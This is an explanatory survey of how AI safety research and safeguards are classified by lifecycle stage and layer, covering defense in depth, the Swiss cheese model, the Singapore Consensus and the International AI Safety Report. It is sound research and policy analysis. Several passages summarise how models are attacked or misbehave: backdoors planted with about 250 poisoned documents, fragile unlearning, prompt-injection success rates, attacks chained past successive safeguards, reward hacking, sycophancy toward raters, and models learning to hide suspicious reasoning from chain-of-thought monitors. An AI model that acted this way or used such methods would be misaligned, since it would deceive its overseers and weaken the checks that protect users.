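# Sorting AI Safety Research by Lifecycle Stage and Layer of Intervention

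## Stages, layers and defense in depth

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Some researchers clean the text that a model learns from, some study the inside of the trained network, and others help institutions withstand attacks that AI makes easier. Researchers who survey the field commonly sort this work by stage, meaning when a method acts during a system's development and use, or by layer, meaning where a safeguard acts: the data, the model, the surrounding software, the developer's organization, or society. They often describe the layers as successive lines of defense, each meant to catch what the others miss. They borrowed this idea from nuclear engineering and the study of industrial accidents, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly.

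### The making of a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of connected nodes, that produces text. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the life of such a model into six stages: data collection, pretraining, fine-tuning, system integration, deployment and monitoring. The report includes testing in fine-tuning and integration, and counts a company's own use of a model as a form of deployment. Testing and internal use are worth treating as separate stages because some safety methods act mainly at those points.

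Data collection comes first. Developers gather a huge number of examples from the internet, remove duplicates and label some of the data. The obvious safety method at this stage is to filter out harmful text so that the model never learns from it.

In pretraining, the model learns general knowledge from this material. The run takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips and uses roughly 10 billion times the computation of the leading training runs of 2010. Nobody knows in advance exactly what the resulting "base model" will be able to do. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that the larger versions of the language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic without explicit training in it. One safety method for this stage is therefore to forecast the finished model's abilities by measuring smaller or earlier versions and extrapolating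 from them.

Developers shape a model's behavior in post-training by giving the base model tasks, marking its responses as good or bad, and updating the weights so that it favors good responses. They use the same procedure for safety when they reward the model for refusing to explain how to build a bomb.

Developers alternate post-training with testing until the results satisfy them, and they typically publish a summary called a system card. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a constantly updated set of tests for this stage, covering hazardous capabilities such as running malicious code or writing convincing falsehoods. They also proposed checking the tests by having researchers plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the tests detect it.

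Then the company's own staff may start using the model. Very little is publicly known about this internal deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Access control, a basic safety method, limits which people and programs can reach the model and which computers it can run on.

A developer can release a model as a finished product that the public uses over the internet, or it can publish the weights for others to download and modify. Products usually come with a content filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. Because the filter is part of the software around the model, a person who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

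Monitoring continues as long as people use the product. Developers inspect its inputs and outputs and fix the problems they find. Anomaly detection is a typical safety method at this stage. A program flags unusual activity, triggers a fail-safe and passes the case to a human. It needs a low rate of false alarms, since people who receive too many start ignoring them.

### When, where and against what

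Mapping one safety method to each stage of a sequence like this is simple, but it combines three separate questions: when the method acts, where it acts, and which failure it is meant to prevent. Many maps do this, and backdoors are an example of why it causes trouble.

A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets a trigger chosen by an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a face-recognition gate that opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. To plant a backdoor in a language model, an attacker might post a few poisoned sentences on a public website. The developer scrapes the site during data collection, training stores the association in the weights, and nothing visible happens until somebody uses the trigger, perhaps long after release. A defender could filter the data, search the weights during testing, or watch the finished product for strange behavior.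 These defenses address the same failure at different stages and layers, so a map that lists backdoors only under data collection would omit the last two.

Security researchers have separated stage from layer more strictly than most. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats from incident databases and the research literature, and records the lifecycle phase of an attack separately from the layer of the asset under attack. Its five layers are data, software, storage, system and network. It puts a model's parameters in the data layer, with passwords and source code, whereas a safety researcher would normally give the model its own layer. Because "layer" has no settled meaning, two classifications that seem to agree may be classifying different things.

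The grid below places five methods by stage and by layer.

| Stage | Data | Model | Surrounding software | Developer's organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data filtering | | | |
| Pretraining | | Interpretability | | |
| Post-training | | Training on human feedback; interpretability | | |
| Testing | | Interpretability | | |
| Internal use | | Interpretability | Content filter | Access control |
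| Release | | | Content filter | Access control |
| Monitoring | | Interpretability | Content filter | |

Interpretability is the study of a model's internals, meaning its weights and activations. It belongs to one layer of intervention but applies at most lifecycle stages. Researchers can examine a base model after pretraining, compare it with the same model after post-training, or look for hidden abilities before release. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that someone would learn to predict a model's capabilities from its weights alone, which might reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Sorting research only by stage means listing interpretability under one stage, usually testing, or repeating it under five.

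Most cells in the grid are empty, but most of the empty cells are not coverage gaps. For example, the data-collection row has no content filter because there is no model output to filter at that stage. An empty cell is a gap only if some risk passes through that stage and layer. The grid has no axis for risks, so identifying gaps also requires an answer to the question about failures.

### Where defense in depth comes from

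Defense in depth is the use of several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The idea entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a more detailed history. Engineers began by putting physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. Because nothing protected the barriers, they added levels of protection: cautious design, control of operation, and equipment to contain an accident. The core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 led them to plan for severe accidents and for emergencies outside the plant.

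The result was a scheme of five levels, which the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) retains:

1. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and surveillance systems detect abnormal operation and correct it.
3. Safety systems handle the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Accident management limits the damage when events go beyond the plan.
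5. Emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from escaped radiation.

These levels follow the progress of an accident, not the construction of the plant, which falls entirely under level 1. Data filtering, pretraining and post-training would likewise all fall under level 1, because each aims to produce a model that does not misbehave in the first place. Showing them on a lifecycle map as three successive lines of defense is a loose use of the nuclear scheme, and it may make a system look better protected than a nuclear engineer would consider it.

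The advisory group also called the independence of the levels "a key element" of the approach, a condition that people who borrow the approach tend to drop. A fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it, which makes it a common-cause failure. Designers respond by physically separating the duplicate safety systems. Independent levels are not feasible against some events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, so engineers rely on better materials, regular inspection and wider margins instead. The group added that having several defenses does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. An AI developer who dismisses a broken filter because the model has had safety training is breaking that rule.

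### The Swiss cheese model and its holes

The psychologist James Reason extended the idea from reactors to organizations. He argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) that disasters result from a combination of many factors, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the drawing that made this argument famous to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. The air safety investigator Rob Lee suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s.

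The best-known version of the Swiss cheese model comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors. Each slice is a defense, such as an alarm, a surgeon or a written procedure, and each hole is a weakness. The holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice seldom matters, and an accident usually happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effects are brief. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, come from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years before something triggers them. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because people can find and fix them before an accident.

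The drawing suggests that the holes line up by luck. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) says explicitly that the holes open and close at random and that harm follows when they align by chance. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of the model, objected that it assumes the barriers are independent. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that such critics attack only the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignore Reason's earlier diagrams, one of which had a separate arrow for management decisions that weaken defenses directly. They have a point, since even the 2000 article includes a case where the holes did not line up by luck, in which the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. A single latent condition, such as time pressure, can also weaken several slices at once.

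Still, people who borrow the model mostly borrow its diagram. Perneger showed the diagram without labels to health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model, and only about half correctly read the arrow as a path toward an accident. A further difficulty for AI is that attackers look for the holes, rewriting a request when a filter blocks it and trying again. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* describes a related problem at nuclear sites, where multiple barriers are not independent layers because they only detect or delay an intruder and still need a response. Several AI monitors that all send their alerts to one overworked reviewer would have the same weakness, and such shared weaknesses can cancel much of the benefit of extra layers.

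### Two earlier ways of sorting the field

Some influential classifications of AI safety problems did not use lifecycle stages. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents by "where in the process things went wrong", with "process" referring to the designer's reasoning rather than the system's lifecycle. It used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

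- The designer may specify the wrong objective. The robot then knocks over a vase because that is the faster route (a negative side effect), or it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking).
- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, and it cannot ask the staff about every object. The authors called this problem scalable oversight.
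- The objective may be right and the learning inadequate. The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or it carries office habits onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The scheme distinguishes causes well but is weaker on timing. Distributional shift, for example, begins with the training data and appears in deployment, so it has no single stage. The scheme also covers only accidents, leaving security, privacy, fairness and policy to other work.

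Two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with two others five years later. That paper has four headings. Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events. Monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected functions inside models. Alignment means building models that pursue hard-to-specify human values. Systemic safety covers the setting in which people use AI, and includes better cyber defense and better forecasting for decision-makers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes these headings as widening the scope of the 2016 list to include monitoring and systemic effects.

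Hendrycks and colleagues also drew a Swiss cheese diagram, which they called highly simplified, with research areas as the slices. This is an odd use of the diagram because a research area is not itself a barrier, though it may produce barriers at several stages. The areas also overlap, since Hendrycks and colleagues put the gaming of flawed objectives under alignment but look to robustness and monitoring for much of the remedy.

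### The use of a map by stage

The same authors complained that researchers often cannot tell which problems to prioritize or how to make progress. This affects newcomers and funders most. A map by stage can guide them in a way that a list of failures cannot, because the stages depend on different resources and techniques, and sometimes different companies carry them out. A newcomer can look for the stages where their skills and access are useful. Hardly anyone outside a large company can rerun the pretraining of a leading model, and forecasts put the computing cost above $1 billion for some models by 2027. Far more people can study the internals of an open-weight model or build a better filter.

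A funder instead needs to find serious risks that receive little work, and to find them early enough. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development. The estimate dates from a 1984 report on buying military aircraft, so it is weak support for spending on data and pretraining in particular. A funder also wants to know whether a new grant would fund a separate line of defense or duplicate an existing one. To judge that, the funder has to know which dependencies the methods share, such as training data, a model or a team of reviewers, and stage labels don't include this information.

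## The Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026

A funder looking for neglected work could start with the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists from competing companies and countries have drawn up twice. The first edition sorts technical AI safety research into three areas and the second into four. The editions are fourteen months apart and share some authors, so comparing them shows how much a classification can change while most of the research it covers stays the same.

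### The making of the two editions

Singapore convened the first meeting on 26 April 2025 and published the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) the following month. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, and academics from China and the United States. A planning committee of eight scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Xue Lan, prepared a draft. It drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen other research agendas, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and the American standards agency NIST. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the committee revised the draft over several rounds.

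The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and led to a new edition in July. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) updated the first text with a third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, following much the same procedure. The new steering committee kept all eight earlier planners and added six people, including Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In both years, contributors spoke for themselves rather than for their employers. The 2026 edition also has a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision.

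Neither edition describes a vote, and the drafters apparently decided what counted as broad agreement after reading the comments. The organizers wrote on the Singapore Conference on AI's page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the field needs research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". A topic could therefore be missing because participants disagreed about it, even if many people work on it. The organizers expected to keep revising the text, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute called "a living document" in its notice on the 2025 edition.

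Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and agents, and leave out research on AI policy. Casper and Mindermann also exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They apply the policy exclusion loosely. Their goals include teaching the public to recognize AI propaganda and scams, and they discuss reputation systems and market rules for AI agents, which could equally be considered topics in economics and law.

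### From three areas to four

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* adopted a defense-in-depth model and named three areas. Risk assessment estimates how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers technical methods for building a trustworthy system. Control covers monitoring the system once it exists and intervening when it misbehaves.

This order only resembles a lifecycle, because development and control are periods in the life of a system but assessment goes on throughout. A developer tests a model before release, and researchers study its effects on real users long afterward. Assessment is also an odd layer of defense, since a test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. The 2025 drafters acknowledged that their areas overlapped, drew them as a Venn diagram, and noted that an external content filter falls in a different area depending on what counts as the system.

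Control was the most stretched of the three categories. The Singapore Consensus took the word from engineering, where it means keeping a system's behavior on target despite disturbances, often with a feedback loop. It also cited Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls to guarantee safety. These ideas fit a program that monitors one model. But the Consensus also put the tracking of chips and AI-generated images across the whole economy under control, along with a single paragraph on helping society cope with disruption, where it's hard to say what the controller would be.

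Casper and Mindermann moved both topics into a new fourth area, societal resilience. They justified the move by pointing to the year's growth in incidents of misuse and malfunction, which they took as a sign that prevention alone was insufficient. They cite an estimate that photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000 percent between 2024 and 2025. A percentage that large mostly reflects a small starting count. They also cite a UNICEF figure that gives a better idea of the scale: 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year.

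Open-weight models strengthen the argument. According to Casper and Mindermann, they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks. Developers have little control over downloaded copies, so the remaining protection has to come from elsewhere, such as faster software patches. Such protection corresponds to level 5 of the nuclear scheme, emergency response outside the plant, which the 2025 Consensus barely covered.

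Coverage of resilience grew from one paragraph in the 2025 edition to six pages in the 2026 edition, while coverage of control shrank from seven pages to four. Much of this change came from moving topics from control to resilience.

| Topic | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking models, AI-generated content and hardware | Control (3.2) | Resilience (4.1) |
| Monitoring users | Control (3.1) | Resilience (4.1) |
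| Responding to incidents | Control (3.1, 3.3) | Resilience (4.2) |
| Authenticating AI agents | Control (3.2) | Resilience (4.3) |
| Honesty of a model's written reasoning | Development, under verification (2.3) | Control (3.1) |
| Tracing behavior back to training data | Development, under verification (2.3) | Development, under design (2.2) |
| Safety guarantees by design | Development, under design (2.2) | Development, under verification (2.3) |
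| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Assessment, own heading (1.6) | Assessment, within system evaluations (1.1) |
| Metrology | Assessment, own heading (1.5) | No heading |

Casper and Mindermann describe ecosystem monitoring, the topic in the first row, as a foundation of resilience because it supports accountability, public understanding and informed governance. That reasoning applies less well to user monitoring, in which a company looks for customers who may be planning an attack or may be in danger themselves. A filter that the same company might run on the same conversations stayed in the control category.

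Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, but this "chain of thought" doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. The 2025 Singapore Consensus treated this problem as part of interpretability, which it used for checking that a system meets its specification. The 2026 edition treated it as part of monitoring a running system. Both placements make sense and the move is harmless, but a funder who compared the two editions might conclude that control research had expanded and development research had shrunk, when only the heading had changed.

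The loss of metrology, the science of measurement, is more serious. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* complained that AI tests lacked standardization, repeatability and precision, and were often weak in three kinds of validity. A test has internal validity if it measures a real ability and not a knack for taking tests. It has external validity if the result holds in actual use, and construct validity if, say, a score for deception measures deception. Casper and Mindermann included some of this in their section on system evaluations, which calls for reproducible benchmarks and a smaller gap between test results and real behavior. That section has no direct counterpart to the earlier call for ways to quantify AI risks that insurers' methods miss.

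The 2026 main report also drops the headings for corrigibility research, which looks for ways to make a powerful system accept correction or shutdown, and for "model organisms", the models with planted flaws that researchers use to check safety methods. The companion report does include interruptibility among its ten principles. The 2025 edition cited a survey that had found model organisms research underrepresented, but a funder who read only the 2026 edition would not learn of that gap.

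### Stages, properties and kinds of system

Below the top level, the drafters sort research by other rules. Both editions divide development into the steps of systems engineering. A specification states how the system should behave. Validation checks whether that behavior is what users and society need, or in the drafters' words, "did I build the right system?" Design and implementation produce the system, and verification checks whether it meets the specification ("did I build the system right?"). These steps are roughly chronological, so the classification still resembles a lifecycle at this level.

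One level further down it doesn't. Casper and Mindermann describe design and implementation as sourcing data, pretraining, post-training and integrating models into systems. A reader might expect a part for each, but the section has these seven:

1. training data and pretraining
2. truthfulness and honesty
3. avoiding hazardous capabilities
4. adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs that someone designed to make the model fail
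5. open-weight models
6. AI agents
7. interaction among several agents

Part 1 is a lifecycle stage, parts 2 to 4 are properties that a good system should have, and parts 5 to 7 are kinds of system. The 2025 Singapore Consensus already mixed sorting rules here, with one stage among six parts, but the headings for open-weight models, agents and groups of agents are new.

Post-training therefore has no heading, and its methods appear under the properties they serve. Adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on attacks to make it resist them, comes under robustness. Machine unlearning, which suppresses dangerous knowledge in a finished model, comes under both hazardous capabilities and open-weight models. System integration has no heading either. Sandboxing, which limits what an agent can access to contain its mistakes, appears under hazardous capabilities as a way of reducing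 autonomy. Counting headings would wrongly suggest coverage gaps in post-training and system integration.

Testing is even more scattered. Casper and Mindermann discuss benchmarks and audits under risk assessment, red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) under verification, and tests that involve retraining a model for harm under open-weight models. Participants in one competition found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products, and these results appear under both system evaluations and adversarial robustness. Deception is also split across sections. Casper and Mindermann keep interpretability under verification, although they mention there that developers also use it in assessment and to monitor running models.

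Mixing the rules can be useful, because an engineer who builds agents wants everything about agent safety in one place, and a strict list of stages would spread it over the whole document. The companion report divides its ten principles consistently among three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. As a result, some principles that concern more than one stage appear under only one. "Least privilege", the rule that an agent should receive only the permissions its task requires, comes under design, even though it prevents harm only when the agent is running. Human oversight comes under operation, even though the tools for it have to be built beforehand.

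### Seven policy areas against four research areas

Casper and Mindermann also provide an index for governments. For each of seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety, it lists the research directions that experts judge most urgent, with the relevant section numbers. These numbers show which of the four research areas each policy area draws on. In the table below, a dash means that the index cites no section from that research area.

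An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task, such as planning an attack, with a model than without it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs, including harmful ones. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads.

| Policy area | Risk assessment | Development | Control | Societal resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
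| Cyber misuse | Threat models, harder tests of attack skills (1.1, 1.3) | Retraining open models for harm as a test (2.2.5) | – | Faster patching, monitoring groups of agents, incident reports (4.1, 4.2) |
| Biological and chemical security | Uplift studies, risk thresholds (1.1, 1.3) | Data filters, unlearning that lasts (2.2.1, 2.2.5) | – | Screening orders for synthetic DNA (4.2) |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Measuring how often harm occurs (1.3) | Data filters, removing abusive capabilities (2.2.1, 2.2.3, 2.2.5) | – | Detection tools, watermarks (4.1) |
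| Mental health and consumer protection | Broad screening, real-world trials, escalation of concerns (1.1, 1.2, 1.3) | Preventing sycophancy (2.1) | – | Identifying vulnerable users, incident reports (4.1, 4.2) |
| AI agents in the economy | Tests that match real-world reliability (1.1) | Sandboxing, defenses against prompt injection, multi-agent red-teaming (2.2.3, 2.2.4, 2.2.6, 2.3.1) | Live monitoring and intervention (3.1) | Identifying agents (4.1) |
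| Open-weight models | – | Worst-case tests, data filters, unlearning (2.2.1, 2.2.5) | – | Tracing harmful models, general resilience (4.1, 4.2) |
| Loss of control | Tests that work despite evaluation awareness, outside access, red lines (1.1, 1.4, 1.5) | – | Readable reasoning, checks on AI overseers, non-agentic guardrails (3.1, 3.2) | Measuring the automation of AI research, visibility of internal use (4.1) |

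Of the 28 cells, 21 have an entry. Societal resilience has one in every row, development in every row except loss of control, and risk assessment in every row except open-weight models. That last gap is easy to overlook because the open-weight row does include testing. Control has only two entries, for agents and loss of control. At least one section number in the index looks like a mistake. The index cites 4.1 for identifying agents, but the main report covers that in 4.3. Both sections belong to resilience, so the table stays the same.

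After the seven areas, Casper and Mindermann list several directions that they say cut across all of them, including risk thresholds, shared incident reporting, and hardware features that let a company prove what it is running without revealing secrets. The hardware features fall partly under control (3.1) and the thresholds under risk assessment. If these entries go into every row, they fill the whole control column and the empty assessment cell for open-weight models, leaving only development for loss of control blank. A government official would therefore be mistaken to read the control column as a warning that almost nobody works on controlling AI that could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

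The boundary between control and resilience also affects which columns are filled. Every row cites section 4.1 or 4.2, and most of the topics in those sections belonged to control in 2025. Under the 2025 headings, control would have had an entry in all seven rows. Its column is now nearly empty although the research is roughly the same, so the number of entries in a column isn't a reliable measure of neglect.

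Casper and Mindermann also contradict the index's blanks elsewhere in the document. The index lists no control work for cyberattacks, sexual imagery or biochemical misuse, but their executive summary refers readers to development, control and resilience together for research against all three. One of their own examples of control, a filter that screens a chatbot's answers for unsafe text, could plainly apply to weapons instructions.

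The entry for open-weight models is blank because Casper and Mindermann classify testing what an attacker could do by retraining a model as development, along with the other work on open-weight models. Such testing is assessment by any ordinary definition. Their choice also makes the cyber row look more complete than it is. This test is its only development entry, so the row includes no way of building a model that is safer against cyber misuse.

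The gap in the index for development under loss of control is harder to explain, because the main report includes relevant research. Under specification, Casper and Mindermann discuss training that accidentally produces power-seeking or sabotage. Under hazardous capabilities, they argue that the hardest systems to control combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and they suggest limiting one of the three. The index includes none of this. Perhaps the experts thought it less urgent than checking the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI, which is the focus of that policy area. Or perhaps they couldn't agree on which training methods to recommend; the document doesn't show which explanation is right.

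An empty cell in a list of selected priorities can mean that the research exists under another heading, that it seemed less urgent, that people disagreed about it, or that nobody is doing it. Only the last is a research gap, and identifying one would require counting papers, researchers or money, which neither edition does. For example, the index doesn't cite the interpretability section for any of the seven policy areas, even though interpretability is an active field of research. Casper and Mindermann say it is unclear whether the newer techniques beat simpler methods in practice, which may be why interpretability didn't make the list.

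### Known methods and their use

Even a perfect map of research would miss some of the failures that most worry Casper and Mindermann, who write in their executive summary that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods. In the chapter on development, they make the weaker claim that "some" were "likely" preventable. They name the methods (prompting, fine-tuning, red-teaming and monitoring) but don't count the incidents or examine them individually, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

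Child safety is probably the clearest example. Casper and Mindermann call the science comparatively mature and say that progress depends mainly on standardization, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily strip out. Some commercial providers still lack effective safeguards against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. In the table, the rows for child safety and for biological and chemical security have the same three cells filled and the same one empty. For biological risks, though, an important method doesn't work yet. The best techniques for making unlearning last withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. More research could help there, whereas much of the work on child safety is getting companies to use the safeguards they already have.

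Similar admissions about topics on the map appear throughout the 2026 edition. Few developers test open-weight models by retraining them for harm, and few organizations audit their own safety processes. Secure arrangements for outside auditors are possible but often missing. Some popular agents ignore "robots.txt", the file that lists what automated visitors to a website may access. Casper and Mindermann say the largest barrier for watermarks and other labels on AI-generated content is simply standardization and integration into products.

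This also complicates the argument for the fourth area. If incidents happened because companies skipped known safeguards, they are evidence for better incentives or enforcement at least as much as for resilience. The two arguments are compatible, since incentives for the original developer won't protect a model that strangers have already downloaded and altered. But they support different spending, and we can't tell how much each deserves without a breakdown of the incidents.

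Casper and Mindermann write that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck and that companies need stronger incentives and accountability. Policy research is outside their scope, so they address only part of this problem, proposing research on why organizations fail to apply safeguards and how auditors could examine a model under time pressure.

They acknowledge other limits too. Not all contributors agree on how to prioritize the research, and the directions within each policy area are unranked, so a funder can't tell from the list what to pay for first. The drafters wrote in English, with contributors from only some parts of the world. Casper and Mindermann add that the conversation leaves out much of humanity, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI.

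### Reception

Early commentary on the 2025 edition was friendly. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, praised it as a concrete, science-driven way to put the OECD's broad AI principles into practice, and as a research roadmap for governments and developers. The OECD wasn't a complete outsider, since Karine Perset, a member of its staff, had contributed to the text. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the priorities focused more on ensuring oversight than on developing new models, and that the document intentionally left out political questions. This commentary suggests that people valued the document as a shared vocabulary, a purpose for which the exact boundaries matter less, but it isn't evidence that the three areas cover the field.

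Both editions recommend that companies and countries share reports of serious AI incidents, as competing aircraft manufacturers share accident data. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot of such reporting at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He argued that the lessons of serious incidents should not stay within one country or company. Singapore convened both scientific meetings, so his proposal is weak evidence that the document has influenced anyone else.

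## The International AI Safety Report's layers of safeguards

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of defense and depicts them as slices of Swiss cheese between a hazard and the harm it could cause. The Singapore Consensus also uses the language of defense in depth, but it lists research topics rather than the defenses themselves.

A map of research and a diagram of safeguards have different gaps. A gap in the safeguards means that something can get through, even if no research is missing. Interpretability may deserve a lot of research money, but it prevents little harm today because companies have hardly used it in finished products. Content filters prevent a good deal of harm, whether or not they need further study.

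### From six stages to four layers

The diagram developed over three documents. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* listed six stages, which are steps in making and running a product, not barriers. The report also recommended "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and called this the Swiss cheese model. It compared the layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together cut the risk of infection substantially.

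Ten months later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to that report, included a Swiss cheese diagram with four layers. The February 2026 report has another Swiss cheese diagram with almost the same caption, but its text sorts technical safeguards into three groups and treats societal resilience as a further layer. The table lines up the three schemes by what they cover.

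| January 2025: stages | November 2025: layers | February 2026: groups in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection, pretraining, fine-tuning | Training interventions | Developing safer models |
| System integration, deployment, monitoring | Deployment interventions | Monitoring and control |
| – | Post-deployment monitoring | Ecosystem monitoring |
| – | Societal resilience | Societal resilience |

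In January 2025, "monitoring" meant a company watching the inputs and outputs of its own product. By November, that counted as a deployment intervention, and "post-deployment monitoring" meant tracing models and AI-generated content as they spread through the world. Matching the January and November schemes by name would therefore pair the wrong categories. The 2026 term, "ecosystem monitoring", is clearer.

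Merging the three training stages brings the scheme closer to the nuclear one but hides a useful distinction. Filtering the training data may keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, while training it to refuse leaves that knowledge in the model for an attacker to extract.

Testing has no layer in either of the later schemes. The 2026 report covers red-teaming and evaluations under risk assessment instead.

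### The evidence for each layer

The most complete list of safeguards in the 2026 report is a table of 17 technical safeguards. Each entry gives a strength and a weakness but no success rate. Content filters get the highest rating, "very effective". The table also rates adversarial training as effective, although Bengio and colleagues write elsewhere that attackers consistently find new ways past it. "Effective" therefore means that a method helps but can still fail. Here are twelve of the entries, condensed.

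| Layer | Safeguard | Use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing safer models | Data curation | Keeps a model from learning dangerous skills | Filters make errors and are hard to scale |
| | Training on human feedback | Teaches helpful behavior | Models learn to please the people who rate them |
| | Adversarial training | Helps a model resist misuse | Attackers invent new attacks |
| | Unlearning | Suppresses a particular dangerous skill | Often fragile, and can damage other skills |
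| | Interpretability and verification | Could give stronger assurance of safety | Rarely competitive in practice |
| Monitoring and control | Content filters | Reduce accidents and misuse | Need extra computation, and some attacks pass |
| | User monitoring | Lets a company cut off malicious users | Misses some misuse and can hinder safety research |
| | Chain-of-thought monitors | Find flaws in a model's written reasoning | The reasoning can mislead |
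| | Human oversight | Allows people to override decisions | People are slow and trust the system too much |
| | Sandboxing | Limits the damage an agent can do | Also limits the jobs it can do |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Watermarks and metadata | Help people recognize AI-generated content | Others can remove or forge them |
| | Model identification | Helps investigators trace a model | Some changes to the model defeat it |

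The numbers come from other parts of the documents, and most concern attacks on the model. In developers' own reports on major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, attackers using prompt injection succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. The success rate had been falling. The November update uses "prompt injection" broadly, for any input designed to get around safeguards.

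An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, independent of the others, then the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 0.5 gives p ≈ 0.067, or about 7%. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that its model resists 93% of attacks, even though anyone willing to try ten times would have even odds of success. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests are much harder to get through than others, so the 7% is only an illustration.

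Some attacks on the training layer also take little effort. The November update cites research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the model's size. Other researchers reversed unlearning by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. Fine-tuning models to write insecure code also led them to give malicious advice about unrelated subjects. The update presents some of these findings as evidence that the resources needed for attack are falling relative to those needed for defense.

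Training on human feedback can fail without any attacker. The 2026 report gives an example in which a user asks for an opinion of a haiku and the model calls it lovely, without mentioning that the last line has six syllables instead of five. Raters tend to reward such flattery. On more serious questions, raters may not know which answer is correct, and researchers are trying to give them AI tools for checking. Bengio and colleagues write that these tools are not yet very reliable and that nobody outside the companies knows how much the leading models' training depends on them.

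The deployment layer has no overall figure comparable to the one for prompt injection. Researchers have shown that an attack built to defeat each safeguard in turn can get through several of them. Monitoring can also become less reliable if a developer uses what a monitor finds in a model's chain of thought as training feedback, because the model may learn to hide the suspicious steps and misbehave anyway. Some developers now require users to approve an agent's plan before it acts, which is a sensible precaution if users read the plan.

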